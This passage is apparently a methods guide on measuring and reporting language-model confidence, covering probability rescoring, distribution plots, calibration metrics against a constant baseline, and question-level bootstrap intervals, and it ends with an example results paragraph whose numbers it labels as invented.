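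Researchers should rescore every condition with the same program and settings. If the original run recorded supposedly raw values, comparing a few of them with the rescored ones can help show whether they were in fact processed with a temperature setting. The sizes of the expected differences suggest that this check is useful. Rounding mostly changes the log-odds by well below 1, but if the recorded values were processed at T = 0.5, the log-odds of a token with a raw probability of 0.99 and one alternative will differ by 4.6.

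Rescoring requires the model's weights or an interface that returns probabilities for text the user supplies. Outsiders cannot rescore outputs of OpenAI's models from GPT-6 onward, because these models return no log-probabilities. Rescoring also fails if the vendor has withdrawn the model or hides the reasoning that preceded an answer, since the answer's probability depends on that reasoning.

A related method, forced decoding, adds text to the model's output before scoring. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) appended "So, the answer is" to a model's reasoning and compared the probabilities of the answer options. This works even when the model wrote its answer in an awkward format. But it measures the model's confidence after a phrase the model may not have written, so a paper that uses this method should quote the phrase.

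### Show the distribution first

A histogram of confidences from 0 to 1 puts most of them in its last bar. Plotting −log₁₀(1 − p) for each confidence p spreads them out. On this axis, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 fall at 1, 2 and 3, and each further unit means a tenfold smaller chance that the sampler would have drawn a different token.

Yu and colleagues counted the tokens of their mixture-of-experts model in ranges that fit this axis. The shares below follow from their counts:

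| Probability | Position on the axis | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 2,824,021 | 23.1% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 1 | 2,337,554 | 19.1% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 1 to 2 | 1,951,864 | 16.0% |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 2 to 3 | 1,549,915 | 12.7% |
| Above 0.999 | Above 3 | 3,562,738 | 29.1% |

With ten equal-width bins, the last three rows would share one bar holding 58% of the tokens.

A value of exactly one lies at infinity on this axis, so it needs its own bar. The table leaves out the 0.5% of tokens for which at least one of the two programs returned exactly one. For the dense model, this share was 3.7%. Researchers can avoid creating more such values by calculating 1 − p from the saved log-probability with the function expm1, which most numerical software includes. Rounding to four decimals creates more of them, since it turns everything above 0.99995 into one.

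Next to the plot, a paper should give the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, the share above 0.99 and the share exactly at one. The choice of these numbers is an inference. The percentiles describe the bulk of the values, and the two shares show how much of the data a conventional summary would treat as identical. Separate plots for correct and incorrect answers show whether the two groups differ.

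The number of distinct values is also worth reporting for stated confidence and answer consistency. Sun and colleagues found that stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 thresholds, depending on the model and dataset, even where it ranked answers well. They kept GPT-5-nano in their results although its stated confidence gave only one threshold. Leaving out such a model would make the method look more reliable than it is.

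### A small set of results

Four results cover the main questions, along with the accuracy:

- AUROC, with ties counted as half, measures discrimination.
- The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination, and stays finite when a value is exactly one.
- A reliability diagram, with equal-count bins and the number of answers in each, shows where confidence and accuracy differ.
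- A constant-confidence baseline gives every answer the model's accuracy on separate questions, and shows what a score achieves without telling any answers apart.

Published evidence supports each of these measures, but the choice of this set is an inference. If the baseline gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy a, its Brier score is a(1 − a) and its AUROC is 0.5.

Comparing a reported score with the baseline can also reveal errors. Ozaki and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.405 for a reasoning version of Phi-4 that answered 79.5% of the questions correctly. A constant confidence of 0.795 would score 0.163, and even a confidence of one for every answer would score only 0.205. They print the usual formula for a single confidence value, but their result is about twice what that formula should give for an overconfident model. They probably summed the squared errors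 over all the answer options, which counts each confident mistake twice.

The main results should not include correlations between bin averages. Müller and colleagues compared confidence methods with such a correlation, weighting every occupied bin equally, which gives rare confidence values too much influence.

### Resample questions, not answers

Several answers to the same question are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the results look more precise than they are. For an average such as accuracy, with m answers to each question and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

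1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 16 answers to each of 200 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 8.5. The 3,200 answers provide as much information as about 376 independent ones, and the correct interval is 2.9 times as wide as the naive one.

The bootstrap avoids this problem if the researcher resamples whole questions. Bao and colleagues use 1,000 rounds for their intervals and resample by problem wherever several responses share one. In a set of 200 questions, each round works as follows:

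1. Draw 200 questions at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers to each drawn question, and include them twice if the question came up twice.
3. Calculate the result, such as AUROC, from these answers.

The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 1,000 results. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method the cluster bootstrap. It also describes a hierarchical version, which resamples the answers within each drawn question as well and gives more conservative intervals.

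The unit to resample is whatever the related results have in common. Ding first resampled the 53 participants, because results from the same participant were related, and then resampled the questions within each participant's data.

*MisleadQA* (2026) compared models on the same draws, so a round with many hard questions affected every model. It treated a rate as undefined, not zero, when a round contained no cases to calculate it from. AUROC should be treated the same way in a round without any wrong answers. One can infer from the same reasoning that a researcher who fits a correction should keep all the answers to a question together, in either the fitting data or the test data.

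### An example

The following results paragraph uses an invented model and invented numbers:

> Model M, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, answered 500 four-option science questions eight times each, reasoning before giving a letter. It ran in bfloat16 on vLLM 0.26.0 with temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 and no penalties. Confidence is the raw probability of the sampled letter, rescored from saved token IDs with the same software. An answer is correct if its letter matches the key, and every output contained a readable letter. The 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of confidence were 0.72, 0.97, 0.998, 0.9998 and 0.99999. Of the 4,000 values, 62% were above 0.99 and 3% were exactly one. Accuracy was 72% (95% interval 69% to 75%) and AUROC was 0.66 (0.62 to 0.70). The Brier score was 0.25. A constant confidence of 0.72, the model's accuracy on 500 other questions, scored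 0.20 (difference 0.05, interval 0.03 to 0.06). In a reliability diagram with ten bins of 400 answers, accuracy rose from 48% in the lowest bin, where confidence averaged 0.70, to 86% in the highest, where confidence averaged more than 0.9999. All intervals come from 1,000 resamples of the questions. The values rank answers better than chance but are too high to use as probabilities of being correct.
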